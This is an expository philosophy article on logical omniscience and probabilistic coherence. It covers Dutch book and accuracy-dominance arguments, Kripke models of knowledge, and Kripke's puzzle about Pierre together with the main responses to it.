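# Logical omniscience and the standard of coherence for agents with uncertain beliefs

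## Ignorance, incoherence and the assumption that agents know all logic

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing, or being certain of, every logical truth and believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. No actual thinker has it, but the two standard mathematical models of belief, probability theory and epistemic logic, both build it in. They describe agents, meaning anything that holds beliefs and might act on them, such as a person, a committee or perhaps a computer program. Probability theory represents an agent's beliefs as numbers, and epistemic logic represents an agent's knowledge by the possibilities it has not ruled out. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists rely on both models, and since the 1960s they have disagreed about whether omniscience is an ideal that real agents fall short of or a defect in the models.

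The disagreement depends on the difference between lacking information and holding beliefs that do not fit together. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. Let X be the claim that a coin under a cup shows heads. An agent who has not looked might have a credence of 0.5 in X and 0.5 in not-X. This agent's only fault is ignorance. A second agent has a credence of 0.7 in X and 0.6 in not-X. Suppose a ticket on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and an agent will buy or sell a ticket at a price equal to its credence in the claim. The second agent will then buy a ticket on X for 0.70 and a ticket on not-X for 0.60. Together the tickets cost 1.30 and pay exactly 1, so the agent loses 0.30 whether the coin shows heads or tails.

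Whoever sells those tickets does not need to look under the cup, because the fault in the second agent's credences can be seen from the two numbers alone. The first agent's problem is ignorance, which a look under the cup would cure.

### Credences and the probability axioms

A set of bets like the one above, each acceptable at the agent's credences and together certain to lose money, is a Dutch book, or sure loss. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it was Bruno de Finetti who in 1937 gave the name "incoherent" to credences that are open to a Dutch book and "coherent" to those that are not. Coherence in this sense amounts to obeying three axioms. Write P(A) for the agent's credence in A:

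1. P(A) is never less than 0.
2. If A is a tautology, a sentence that its logical form alone makes true, then P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

For each axiom, a set of bets can turn a violation into a loss. An agent with a negative credence sells a ticket at a negative price, so it pays someone to take the ticket and may owe the prize as well. An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology sells a ticket for 0.90 and is certain to owe 1 on it. For the third axiom, suppose that A and B exclude each other and that the agent has credence 0.3 in each but only 0.5 in "A or B". It buys the tickets on A and on B for a total of 0.60 and sells the ticket on "A or B" for 0.50. It loses 0.10 whatever happens, because it owes any prize it collects on A or B to the holder of the third ticket. Credences of 0.7 in X and 0.6 in not-X violate the second and third axioms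 together, because the third requires credence 1.3 in "X or not-X" and the second requires 1.

Conversely, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that if credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Equivalently, credences are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the possible worlds, meaning the complete and logically consistent ways things could be, so that the credence in each claim equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation are coherent. So are 0.9 and 0.1, even with no evidence behind them, and a coherent agent can be wrong about nearly everything.

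It would be a mistake to read the bets as a forecast that incoherent agents will go broke. They can decline to bet, and if the agent with credences 0.7 and 0.6 sold both tickets instead of buying them, it would make a certain profit of 0.30. The bets are better taken as a diagnosis. The agent values at 1.30 a pair of tickets that is worth exactly 1 in every possible case. (Some philosophers defend the axioms without any bets, on the ground that for any incoherent credences some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case.)

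One consequence of the axioms is that every logical truth gets credence 1. In its narrowest form, the second axiom covers only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". This leaves out the sentence "if *b* has property F, then something has property F", even though anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. Many authors therefore state the axiom for all logical truths, and some for all necessary truths, such as that nothing is both red and green all over. If we picture credences as weights spread over worlds, a logical truth gets the whole weight of 1 because it is true in every world, however long it is and whether or not anyone has proved it.

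The other consequence concerns what follows from what. Suppose that Y is a logical consequence of X.

1. X and not-Y cannot both be true, so by the third axiom P(X or not-Y) = P(X) + P(not-Y).
2. For any claim A, the second and third axioms give P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Neither term is negative, so no credence exceeds 1, and P(X) + P(not-Y) is at most 1.
3. By the same equation P(not-Y) = 1 − P(Y). Putting this into step 2 gives P(X) + 1 − P(Y) ≤ 1, and therefore P(X) ≤ P(Y).

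A coherent agent gives a consequence at least as much credence as the claim it follows from. Suppose Y follows from X, but an agent has credence 0.8 in X and 0.5 in Y. The agent buys a ticket on X for 0.80 and sells one on Y for 0.50, which leaves it down 0.30. If X is true, Y is true as well and the two prizes cancel. If X is false, the agent collects nothing and may still have to pay out on Y. If X also follows from Y, the rule applies in both directions, so the two credences must be equal.

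Doubt can build up when a conclusion needs several premises. If Y follows from two claims together, each with credence 0.9, the axioms require only that Y have a credence of at least 0.8.

### Kripke's models of knowledge

Epistemic logic describes knowledge without using numbers. Its central idea comes from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962): to know something is to have information that excludes every possibility in which it is false. This idea is usually made precise with a Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines such a model as a set of possible worlds, a list of which basic sentences are true in which worlds, and an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the agent could not rule out if it were there. The agent knows a sentence in a given world if and only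 if the sentence is true in every world accessible from that world.

The encyclopedia's example is Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. Her hen clucks all the time and her dog never barks. Three worlds are enough to show how the model works:

- In world 1 there is a hen in the yard and also a dog.
- In world 2 there is a hen and no dog. This is how things really are.
- In world 3 there is neither.

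Zoe hears clucking, which rules out world 3. Nothing she hears separates world 1 from world 2, so both are accessible to her. Both contain a hen, so she knows that there is a hen, but only one contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. The model represents ignorance as a difference between accessible worlds, which seems to work well for this kind of ignorance.

The trouble is that Zoe also knows everything else that is true in both worlds 1 and 2. She knows "There is a dog in the yard or there is not", which is reasonable. But she also knows every tautology, even one ten thousand symbols long, because tautologies are true in every world. She also knows any sentence S that follows from "there is a hen in the yard", however long the proof, because S is true in every consistent world that contains the hen, and both of her remaining worlds contain it. Nothing in the model corresponds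 to Zoe working this out. Knowledge here means only that a sentence is true in every accessible world, and a logical truth meets that condition before she has ruled out any worlds.

One can also prove the same result without drawing any worlds. Epistemic logicians use a principle called axiom K, by which an agent that knows both φ and "if φ then ψ" also knows ψ. They also use a rule of generalization, by which the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Suppose that the agent knows φ and that "if φ then ψ" is a theorem. Then the agent knows "if φ then ψ" by generalization, so it knows ψ by axiom K.

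Changing the accessibility relation cannot remove logical omniscience, even though the relation is where a Kripke model represents the agent's limitations. Other principles of epistemic logic do depend on properties of the relation. Whatever the agent knows is true if every world is accessible from itself, and the agent knows what it knows if the relation is transitive (if a second world is accessible from the first and a third from the second, then the third is accessible from the first). Axiom K, however, holds in every Kripke model, whatever the relation. A modeller can therefore redraw the links between worlds so that Zoe misses facts or is unsure what she knows, but not so that she misses the logical consequences of what she knows. That requires changing the worlds themselves or the rule for knowledge.

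### The forms of logical omniscience

"Logical omniscience" covers several conditions, and an agent can fail some without failing others. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven, all about knowledge. Most of the debate concerns three of these, and a fourth condition, about belief, should be added to them.

| Form | What it requires | Why Kripke models have it |
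|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of all validities | The agent knows every logical truth. | A logical truth is true in every world. |
| Closure under known implication | If the agent knows X and also knows "if X then Y", it knows Y. | Any world where both are true is a world where Y is true. |
| Closure under logical consequence | If Y follows from what the agent knows, it knows Y, even if it has never noticed the connection. | No consistent world makes the premises true and Y false. |
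| No contradictory beliefs | The agent never believes both X and not-X. | They have it only on the added assumption that at least one world is always accessible. |

Closure under known implication requires agents to use implications they already know. Someone who knows that the shop shuts at five on Sundays, and that today is Sunday, can be expected to conclude that it will be shut at six today. Closure under logical consequence also covers implications that perhaps nobody has found yet, and is much harder to defend.

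Jago ranks closure under consequence as the strongest form, from which the others on his list follow. That is right for Kripke models, but elsewhere it depends on whether the agent may combine its beliefs as premises. Suppose that an agent counts as believing whatever it gives a credence of at least 0.9. It gives credence 0.8 to X and Y both being true, 0.1 to X being true and Y false, and 0.1 to both being false. X and "if X then Y" then each have credence 0.9, but Y has only 0.8. The agent therefore believes the first two but not Y, so its beliefs are not closed under known implication. It still believes every logical truth and every consequence of each single belief, because a consequence never has a lower credence than its source. Perfectly coherent credences therefore do not guarantee every form of omniscience for all-or-nothing belief.

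An agent can't know contradictory claims, because whatever an agent knows is true and contradictory claims are never both true. For belief, logicians have to add a ban on contradictions as a separate assumption. Without it, an agent in a Kripke model can believe both X and not-X, but only if the agent has no accessible worlds, because no consistent world contains both. Every sentence is then vacuously true in all accessible worlds, so the agent believes everything. The models therefore allow only agents who are perfectly consistent and agents who believe everything. They can't represent someone who holds a pair of contradictory beliefs but is otherwise sane, though Kripke himself later described such a person, a Frenchman called Pierre.

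### Hard theorems and bad sums

Hintikka knew that his logic did not fully describe what ordinary people know. He wrote in 1962 that a person who knows *p* may not know *q*, even if *q* follows from *p*, because the person "may fail to see that p entails q". He kept the rules of his logic but reinterpreted them as rules about which denials an agent could defend when challenged.

The problem with assuming that agents know all logic depends on the theory. As a description of what people know, a Kripke model is false of everyone. Probability theory usually serves as a norm instead. Probabilism is the view that credences are rational only if they obey the probability axioms. People's failure to follow a norm is no objection to it, so the objection must be that probabilism counts people who have reasoned well as irrational.

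Dogramaci (2018) presses this objection in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* with cases from mathematics. Fermat's last theorem follows from standard mathematical axioms, so probabilism implies that nobody was ever entitled to be less confident of the theorem than of those axioms, even in the centuries when there was no proof. Andrew Wiles's first public presentation of a proof did not settle the matter either, because that version contained an error. Similarly, the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory, but until somebody proved this, a careful mathematician might well have found one more plausible than another. Under probabilism, any such difference was a failure of rationality, which is hard to believe.

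Dogramaci points out that requiring rational agents to take only easy logical steps still requires them to believe every first-order consequence of their beliefs. Suppose an agent must accept whatever follows from its beliefs by one application of a simple rule, such as inferring Y from X and "if X then Y", but may miss anything more remote. Once the agent takes one easy step, the conclusion is among its beliefs, and the requirement applies again to the next step. First-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some", in which mathematicians can state most of their proofs) has systems of simple rules that reach every consequence in a finite number of steps. An agent that lacks any of these consequences must therefore have missed an easy step and broken the requirement.

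The difficulty also arises outside mathematics. The entry *Logical Uncertainty* on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss reasoning and AI, notes that ordinary learning from evidence depends on the same assumption. To judge how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, an agent has to know how probable the hypothesis makes the observation. The agent therefore has to know what the hypothesis implies, and a physicist with a new theory may need years of calculation to find out.

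The same entry gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Most people would give credence 0.5 to its being odd and 0.5 to its being even. The agent who had not looked under the cup had the same credences about the coin, and here they seem to express the same blameless ignorance. The two tickets together cost 1.00 and pay 1. But the laws of arithmetic determine whether the digit is odd or even, so an agent that is certain of those laws must give one answer credence 1 and the other 0. For that agent, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are incoherent.

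The incoherence also spreads to the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the digit is even. "The digit is odd" then contradicts arithmetic, and in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Since a consequence must have at least as much credence as the sentence it follows from, an agent that puts 0.5 on "odd" should put at least 0.5 on everything, including the claim that it will win a billion dollars by betting on the digit. According to LessWrong, it should then be willing to pay $500 million for the bet. No sensible person reasons this way, but the example shows that to allow doubt about mathematics, we must weaken the rule about consequences somewhere as well as drop the demand for certainty in logical truths.

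The digit and the pair 0.7 and 0.6 differ in what the bookmaker must know. Anyone who can add can arrange the sure loss against 0.7 and 0.6. Against 0.5 on the digit, the bookmaker has to buy the ticket on the true answer for 0.50 and collect 1, and can do that on purpose only after computing the digit. The loss is "sure" in that it occurs in every possible case, even if neither party can foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books discusses this ambiguity and finds no easy way to resolve it. If a sure loss had to be foreseeable, an agent could give some credence to a necessary falsehood without being open to such a loss, so the argument would no longer support the axioms as they stand. If it had to be detectable by a mechanical test, the axioms would again be too strong, because no procedure decides in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. The entry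 adds that for someone with no idea about a claim's logical status, a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than full confidence, even if the claim is a logical truth.

Even where a mechanical test exists, it may be too slow to help. In propositional logic, one can always check whether a sentence is a tautology by going through every combination of true and false for its basic claims. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introductory post on the same forum, uses bets to show how hard such a check can be. In the example, a seller offers tickets on *n* clauses, each of which joins three basic claims or their denials with "and". Each ticket costs 1 and pays *n* + 1 if its clause is true. Someone who buys the whole set for *n* is certain to profit if every combination of true and false makes at least one clause true, and otherwise might lose everything. The profit is therefore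 certain exactly when the sentence "clause 1 or clause 2 or …", continued through all *n*, is a tautology. Finding out whether the set is a Dutch book against the seller means solving a problem for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of clauses grows.

De Finetti's definition of coherence depends on whether a losing set of bets exists, not on how hard the set is to find. A mathematician in 1980 who was certain of the axioms and gave Fermat's theorem a credence of 0.9 would have sold for 0.90 a ticket that was bound to pay 1, for a certain loss of 0.10. Under the definition, this is the same fault as paying a total of 1.30 for a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails.

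## Kripke's Pierre: contradictory beliefs without a failure of reasoning

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He has heard a good deal about a distant city called "Londres", and he concludes "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to England and settles in an ugly part of London, which he rarely leaves. His neighbours speak no French, so he learns English by talking to them, without translating. Like them, he calls the city around him "London", and he sincerely says "London is not pretty". In French he still says "Londres est jolie", because he assumes the two names refer to different cities. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

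Two principles that people ordinarily use to report beliefs lead to trouble here. By the principle of disquotation, anyone who speaks English normally and sincerely agrees to the sentence "p" after thinking about it believes that p. (The conditions are there to rule out lies, irony and slips of the tongue.) French has a matching principle. By the principle of translation, a sentence that is true in one language remains true when we translate it into another. Kripke applies them as follows:

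1. Pierre sincerely agrees to "Londres est jolie". By the French principle of disquotation, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre also sincerely agrees to "London is not pretty". By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Both conclusions are hard to reject. Before he left France, Pierre was like any other French speaker who thought London was pretty. If his later move could show that he never believed it, we could not say what Marie, who has never left France, believes today without knowing whether she will one day learn English. He also does not seem to have dropped the belief since then, because he still repeats everything he said in French and insists that he has not changed his mind.

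If we denied that Pierre holds the belief he expresses in English, we would have to treat him differently from neighbours who speak the same language and know the same things. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and his memories of France. Pierre would then be just like his neighbours, and we would say that he believes London is not pretty. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give him a new belief, so he must have had this one already.

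### Why logic cannot help Pierre

The remaining option is to accept both reports and say that Pierre contradicts himself. Kripke finds this wrong too, because Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen." Even if Pierre were a leading logician who would never knowingly let a contradiction stand, he could not find this one by thinking, because nothing he knows implies that London is Londres.

Suppose instead that in France Pierre had said only that if New York is pretty, Londres is pretty too. In England he comes to think that London is not pretty. We would report him as believing "If New York is pretty, London is pretty" and "London is not pretty". These beliefs entail, in one easy step, that New York is not pretty. Pierre does not draw that conclusion, and he would be reasoning badly if he did, because as far as he knows, his premises are about two different cities.

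Kripke argues that Pierre might not discover his mistake even by reflecting on what he means by each name. Suppose Pierre thinks of "Londres" as the capital of "Angleterre", and of "London" as the capital of "England". These are the same description in two languages, but Pierre can still believe they describe different cities if he supposes that Angleterre and England are different countries. The problem can also arise within one language. Peter hears of a pianist named Paderewski and agrees that "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister named Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians can be musical, so he assumes this is another man and says "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the prime minister were the same man, but Peter cannot find that out by examining his own thoughts.

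The tickets from the coin example show how Pierre's position differs from plain incoherence. Suppose he has credence 0.7 that Londres is pretty and 0.6 that London is not, and buys a ticket on each claim at those prices. He is certain to lose 0.30, like the agent who bet on the coin at the same prices. But that agent could have discovered the loss by adding the two prices. As far as Pierre can tell, his tickets are on different cities and might both pay, so 1.30 is a sensible price for the pair. A bookmaker has to know that Londres is London to exploit him.

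### A test for fault

Kripke notes that we normally criticise people who contradict themselves more severely than people who are simply wrong. His explanation is that anyone with contradictory beliefs is in principle able to notice and correct them. If that is the reason, the harsher criticism does not apply to someone who could not have noticed the contradiction. This suggests that a contradiction is the agent's fault only if the agent could find it by reasoning from the information it already has.

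The test is an inference from the case, and Kripke does not state it. *A Puzzle About Belief* does not mention logical omniscience either. It is about names, and whether swapping two names for the same thing can make a true report of someone's beliefs false. The closest it comes to logical omniscience is a remark about how much logic we must assume a speaker has if we are to treat agreement to "not p" as a sign that the speaker does not believe p. For this, Kripke assumes only that the speaker does not, after reflection, believe both a claim and its direct negation. He adds that the speaker may still hold several beliefs that together entail a contradiction.

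Kripke's puzzle about Pierre is separate from his models described earlier. The models make every agent logically omniscient, regardless of what Kripke thought about real people. The puzzle concerns when we may blame someone for conflicting beliefs, and it provides no way to repair the models.

"Could find" in the test is ambiguous. It might mean that correct reasoning of any length would expose the contradiction, or that this agent could manage the reasoning with the time and ability it has. Pierre is not at fault on either reading, because no amount of reasoning would reveal the contradiction to him. But someone who misses a proof that they lacked the time or ability to find would be at fault on the first reading and not on the second.

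### Whether Pierre really contradicts himself

Kripke offers no solution to the puzzle. Others have tried to explain how Pierre can be blameless when the reports about him seem to describe a contradiction.

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts both reports and that Pierre is consistent. He therefore gives up a natural view of what such reports mean. On that view, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" attributes to Pierre a belief that is true in exactly the possible worlds where London itself is pretty, and beliefs are inconsistent if no world makes them all true. There is no world where London is both pretty and not pretty, so the view makes Pierre inconsistent.

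To show what Pierre does believe, Lewis describes a possible world in which Pierre is right about everything. In that world, the English have made Bristol beautiful and renamed it "Londer". The French call it "Londres" and rightly praise it. London has decayed into slums, and nobody mentions it to Pierre before he moves there. Pierre's experiences there would be just the same as in the actual world, and he would not be surprised to learn that he lived in the world Lewis describes. He is ignorant in the same way as Zoe, who could not tell whether there was a dog in her yard, because he cannot rule out a world that is not the actual one.

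This also makes his credences coherent. We can divide a total weight of 1 over worlds like the one with Londer:

- 0.42 goes to worlds where the city he heard about is pretty and the city he lives in is not.
- 0.28 goes to worlds where both are pretty.
- 0.18 goes to worlds where neither is.
- 0.12 goes to worlds where only the city he lives in is pretty.

Pierre then has a credence of 0.70 that the city he heard about is pretty and 0.60 that the city he lives in is not pretty. If we treat both as credences about London itself, they still break the axioms, so whether Pierre is coherent depends on what we take his credences to be about.

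The same method does not work for the mathematician who was certain of the axioms in 1980 but gave Fermat's last theorem a credence of 0.9. There is no possible world where the axioms are true and the theorem false, however we rename things in it, so there is no world to which the mathematician could assign the remaining 0.1. (Robert Stalnaker proposes, as discussed later, that such doubts are really about words.) Lewis shows how a perfect logician can be in Pierre's position, but his account does not cover imperfect logicians.

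An objector might say that the world with Londer does not fit Pierre's beliefs, because Pierre believes that London is pretty and in that world it is ugly. Lewis answers that it depends on what we want a description of someone's beliefs to capture. If it covers only what is in Pierre's head, the world does fit. If it also covers how his thoughts are connected to things around him, we should not expect every conflict to be discoverable by logic, because the conflict depends partly on facts outside his head. This seems right, so before we apply the test for fault and blame agents for a contradiction, we need to know whether it lies in how they see things or only in how we report their beliefs.

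Jacobson-Horowitz (2005), in *Disquotation and Proper Names*, goes further and argues that disquotation never works for sentences containing names. In her view, the reports it produces depend only on what a name refers to and miss a difference between what Pierre thinks when he uses "Londres" and when he uses "London". A serious drawback of her view is that it also rules out the ordinary inference from Marie's "Londres est jolie" to the conclusion that Marie believes London is pretty. Jacobson-Horowitz grants that people do report beliefs this way.

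Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs but thinks he is "completely excused" for them. On Salmon's definitions, normal speakers take an everyday sentence to mean what it means in their language, and sincere speakers agree to a sentence because they believe what they take it to mean. Pierre speaks both languages normally and is sincere in both, so he believes that London is pretty and also that it is not. Kripke's objection also assumes that a rational Pierre would not have contradictory beliefs, but Salmon rejects this assumption as less secure than the others. His argument depends heavily on his definitions, however. Someone who agrees with Lewis could reply that Pierre can speak perfectly good French without his belief having the content that the French sentence has.

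In *Illogical Belief*, Salmon (1989) explains how a rational person could have contradictory beliefs. He treats belief as a relation between a person, a claim and a way of taking the claim, which he calls a guise. Pierre accepts the claim that London is pretty under the guise he associates with the French sentence, and accepts its negation under an English guise. A fully rational person can have conflicting attitudes to one claim only by taking it in different ways. One odd result of the theory is that Lois Lane, in the Superman stories, believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she accepts that Superman is Superman and for Salmon this is the same claim. He accepts this result and argues that people deny it because they confuse what she believes with how she takes it.

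If Salmon is right, closure can fail even for easy inferences. Closure under known implication requires only that people put together things they already accept. But in the New York version of the story, Pierre believes both premises, is an excellent logician, and still cannot properly draw the conclusion. Frances (1999), in *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles*, likewise argues that a correct account of the puzzle refutes closure principles used in many arguments about knowledge. On Lewis's account, as on Salmon's, Pierre has done nothing wrong, but his premises are about two cities, so the case is not a counterexample to closure.

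Goldstein, in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, thinks Pierre was at fault for believing too much on too little evidence. He contrasts Pierre with someone who accepts several premises and denies a conclusion until Sherlock Holmes shows that it follows from them. That person would keep the premises and accept the conclusion. Pierre, on learning that London is Londres, would instead realise that he had seen pictures of some parts of a large city and lived in others, and that neither gave him good grounds for a verdict on the whole. Goldstein adds that Pierre's neighbours have been just as careless.

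That last remark suggests that he has found a fault other than incoherence. The neighbours have no contradictory beliefs, so whatever they share with Pierre cannot be what makes him puzzling. More caution would not necessarily remove the conflict either. Pierre's credences of 0.7 and 0.6 are already cautious, and he would still lose 0.30 by betting on them. The comparison with Holmes also depends on Goldstein's assumption that the premises are beyond dispute. If the evidence against the conclusion were as good as the evidence for the premises, the person who hears Holmes's proof would be as unsure as Pierre about what to give up.

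### Correction by argument alone

Jago sets out the notion of defensibility that Hintikka offered in 1962 for people who miss a consequence of what they know. Suppose someone knows the axioms of arithmetic but says that she does not know whether a certain theorem is true, and suppose there is an argument she would be willing to accept which shows that the theorem follows from the axioms. It would then be irrational for her to go on saying that she does not know, and Hintikka calls her position indefensible. The thought is that she would have reached the theorem if she had followed the consequences of her knowledge far enough. Argument alone can correct her, because she needs no new evidence.

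Roderick Chisholm objected that the label is misapplied. If someone does not know the theorem, it is true to say so, and any fault lies in her failure to draw the conclusion. Jago raises the more serious objection that what people would accept through argument does not match what Hintikka's logic requires them to know. Almost anyone would accept, with little or no argument, that nothing is both red and green all over, but the logic does not require agents to know it. Yet it does require them to know consequences too long for any human to read, and consequences whose proofs they would refuse to accept, as intuitionist logicians refuse some standard proofs.

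We could drop the condition about acceptance and call her position indefensible whenever the theorem can be logically proved from what she knows. This fits the logic exactly, but Jago points out that it no longer justifies the claim that agents should know the consequences of what they know. It only repeats that these are consequences. Hintikka later stopped defending omniscience in this way. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989, first published in 1975), he calls the assumption "obviously mistaken".

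Pierre's case is a further reason to keep the condition about acceptance, at least if we extend the notion from knowledge to belief. On Salmon's account, "New York is not pretty" follows logically from two things Pierre believes. If the existence of a proof were enough, his refusal to draw the conclusion would be indefensible. But he would not accept the argument. He would have no reason to accept the premise that London is pretty if New York is when the argument is entirely in English, or the premise "Londres n'est pas jolie" when it is entirely in French. To change his mind, someone would have to tell him that London is Londres, which is new information to him.

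The table compares Pierre with the agent who bet on the coin and with the mathematician. Its last column uses Hintikka's original notion, which requires an argument that the agent would accept.

| Agent | What would expose the conflict | Could the agent find it by reasoning? | Could argument alone correct the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in not-heads | Adding two numbers | Yes, easily | Yes |
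| The mathematician in 1980 | A proof nobody had found | In principle, but not in practice | Yes, once someone has the proof |
| Pierre | The news that London is Londres | No | No |

The two tests agree about the coin and about Pierre, but the mathematician is a harder case. If "could find" covers reasoning of any length, the test of fault lets us blame the mathematician for giving the theorem only 0.9. If it covers only reasoning the mathematician could realistically have done, there is no fault. On Hintikka's notion the mathematician is open to correction, but that is a milder charge. Hintikka calls it irrational to persist after hearing an argument one accepts, and in 1980 nobody could supply the argument.

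Pierre's case cannot settle which reading is right. Kripke lets him be as good a logician as we like, so his contradictory beliefs don't come from limited reasoning. Someone who thinks ideal agents know all of logic can therefore excuse Pierre and still count the mathematician's 0.9 credence as a failure of rationality.

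## The view that full coherence is the ideal for everyone

On this view, a mathematician who gave Fermat's last theorem a credence of 0.9 in 1980 fell short of an ideal that applies to every thinker. The mathematician may have done nothing wrong, just as a good chess player does nothing wrong by losing to a perfect one. But the credence could have been better without any new evidence about the world. Defenders of the view have to explain what "better" means, and why the ideal includes knowing all of logic but not the number of stars in the Milky Way.

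### Closer to the truth in every case

The sure-loss argument measures the fault in an agent's credences by the money the agent would lose. Another argument measures it by distance from the truth, so it does not depend on bets. A true claim has the value 1 and a false claim has the value 0. The error of a credence is the square of its distance from the claim's value, and the error of a set of credences is the sum of these squares. A set of credences is accuracy-dominated if some other set has a smaller error in every possible case.

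The agent with credences of 0.7 in X and 0.6 in not-X is in this situation:

| Credences in X and not-X | Error if X is true | Error if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The second pair is better by 0.045 whether the coin shows heads or tails, so the agent can see that 0.7 and 0.6 are worse without knowing anything about the coin.

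The credences 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 0.3 too much, and subtracting half of this excess from each gives the better pair, 0.55 and 0.45. The same method works for any pair that does not add up to 1. If the new credences are *a* and *b*, which add up to 1, then the old ones are *a* + *e*/2 and *b* + *e*/2, where *e* is the excess.

1. If X is true, the old credence in X is off by *b* − *e*/2 and the old credence in not-X by *b* + *e*/2. The squares add up to 2*b*² + *e*²/2.
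2. The new credences are each off by *b*, for a total of 2*b*².
3. If X is false, the same sums hold with *a* in place of *b*.

The new pair is better by *e*²/2 in both cases. With an excess of 0.3, that is 0.045.

No pair dominates 0.55 and 0.45, because these credences give the smallest possible average error when we weight the two cases by 0.55 and 0.45. A pair with a smaller error in both cases would also have a smaller average. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one, for any number of claims and for a family of error measures that includes squared error.

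If we added up plain distances instead of squared ones, both pairs in the table would have errors of 0.9 and 1.1, and no pair could dominate another, because each pair's two errors always add up to 2. The usual reply is that plain distance is a bad measure of accuracy, because by that measure someone with a credence of 0.55 in a claim would expect to reduce their error by becoming certain of it.

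### Which cases count

The table has no column for a case in which X and not-X are both true. In such a case, 0.7 and 0.6 would have an error of 0.25, against 0.505 for the supposedly better pair, so that pair would not dominate. This hardly matters for the coin, because nobody takes that case seriously.

Which cases we count matters a great deal for the googolth digit of pi. Suppose again that the digit is even. If we count only cases that mathematics allows, the only case is the one in which the digit is even. Credences of 0.5 in "odd" and 0.5 in "even" then have an error of 0.5, while certainty that the digit is even has an error of 0. If we add a case in which the digit is odd, the 0.5 credences have an error of 0.5 in both cases, and certainty that the digit is even has an error of 2 in the added case. No other pair of credences has a lower error than the 0.5 credences in both cases.

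The accuracy argument therefore counts against doubt about the digit only if we have already decided to ignore impossible cases. The sure-loss argument depends on the same decision. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed restricting the sure-loss argument to cases the agent has not ruled out, and one could restrict the accuracy argument in the same way, as the next section explains.

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, compares several ways of choosing the cases. Counting every way things could really have been would require Pierre to be certain that London and Londres are one city, because they could not have been different cities. It would even require agents to know every fact about the actual world, because if something is true, then it is necessarily true that it is actually true.

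David Chalmers proposes counting only the fully specific possibilities that an ideal reasoner could not conclusively rule out by thought alone. This would excuse Pierre but not the mathematician. Smithies is sympathetic to this proposal and thinks his own arguments extend beyond logic to subjects such as arithmetic, though he defends them only for logic. It is hard to say why an ideal reasoner's abilities, rather than the agent's own, should determine which possibilities count.

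### Having a justification and being able to use it

Richard Foley objected in 1993 that the view singles out logic without good reason. A being that knew all of logic would do better than we do, but so would a being that knew every ordinary fact, and nobody thinks ignorance of ordinary facts is irrational.

Smithies replies by imagining a demon that makes false things seem true. If the demon deceives people about their surroundings, they may believe many falsehoods and still be perfectly rational. But if it makes contradictions seem true, or makes someone doubt that "A and B" is true when A and B are both true, it has damaged their rationality.

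He also borrows an example from a 2004 book by the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is close by and that such cubs mean danger for anyone around them, but she does not put the two together. Cherry also knows that people near bear cubs are in danger, but does not know that Kelly is near one. Neither of them concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly, because Cherry could not work out where Kelly is by reasoning alone. Christensen argues that an agent who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would know all of logic.

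The demon's victims get very simple logic wrong, so their case does not show that missing a hard theorem is a fault. The bear example is more relevant to hard theorems because, as Dogramaci observed, easy steps eventually lead to every first-order consequence of an agent's beliefs. But someone could accept that Kelly is at fault for missing one step and still deny that missing the result of a million steps is the same sort of fault.

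Smithies explains the difference between logic and ordinary facts by the source of our justification. Experience justifies our beliefs about the world, and since experience can mislead us, a rational agent can be wrong about the world. He argues that the logical facts themselves justify our beliefs about logic. If a sentence is a logical truth, that alone justifies being certain of it, and no experience can take this justification away. Everyone who can understand the sentence therefore has this justification, including people who have never seen a proof or could not follow one.

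Smithies avoids putting a lucky guess on a level with a proof by distinguishing between having a justification and using it. Suppose two people, whom he calls Good and Bad, believe the same theorem, Good after proving it and Bad after guessing. Both have a justification for the belief, but only Good uses it. Using it requires forming the belief in a way that reliably distinguishes logical truths from falsehoods, and Bad would have believed a false sentence just as readily. Similarly, if I look at a hen with 48 speckles, my experience may justify the belief that there are 48, but I can't use that justification if I would have said 48 just as readily on seeing 47.

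If the account extends to arithmetic, the mathematician in 1980 already had a justification for being certain of Fermat's theorem but no way to use it. On this account, a proof lets people use a justification they already have and does not create a new one.

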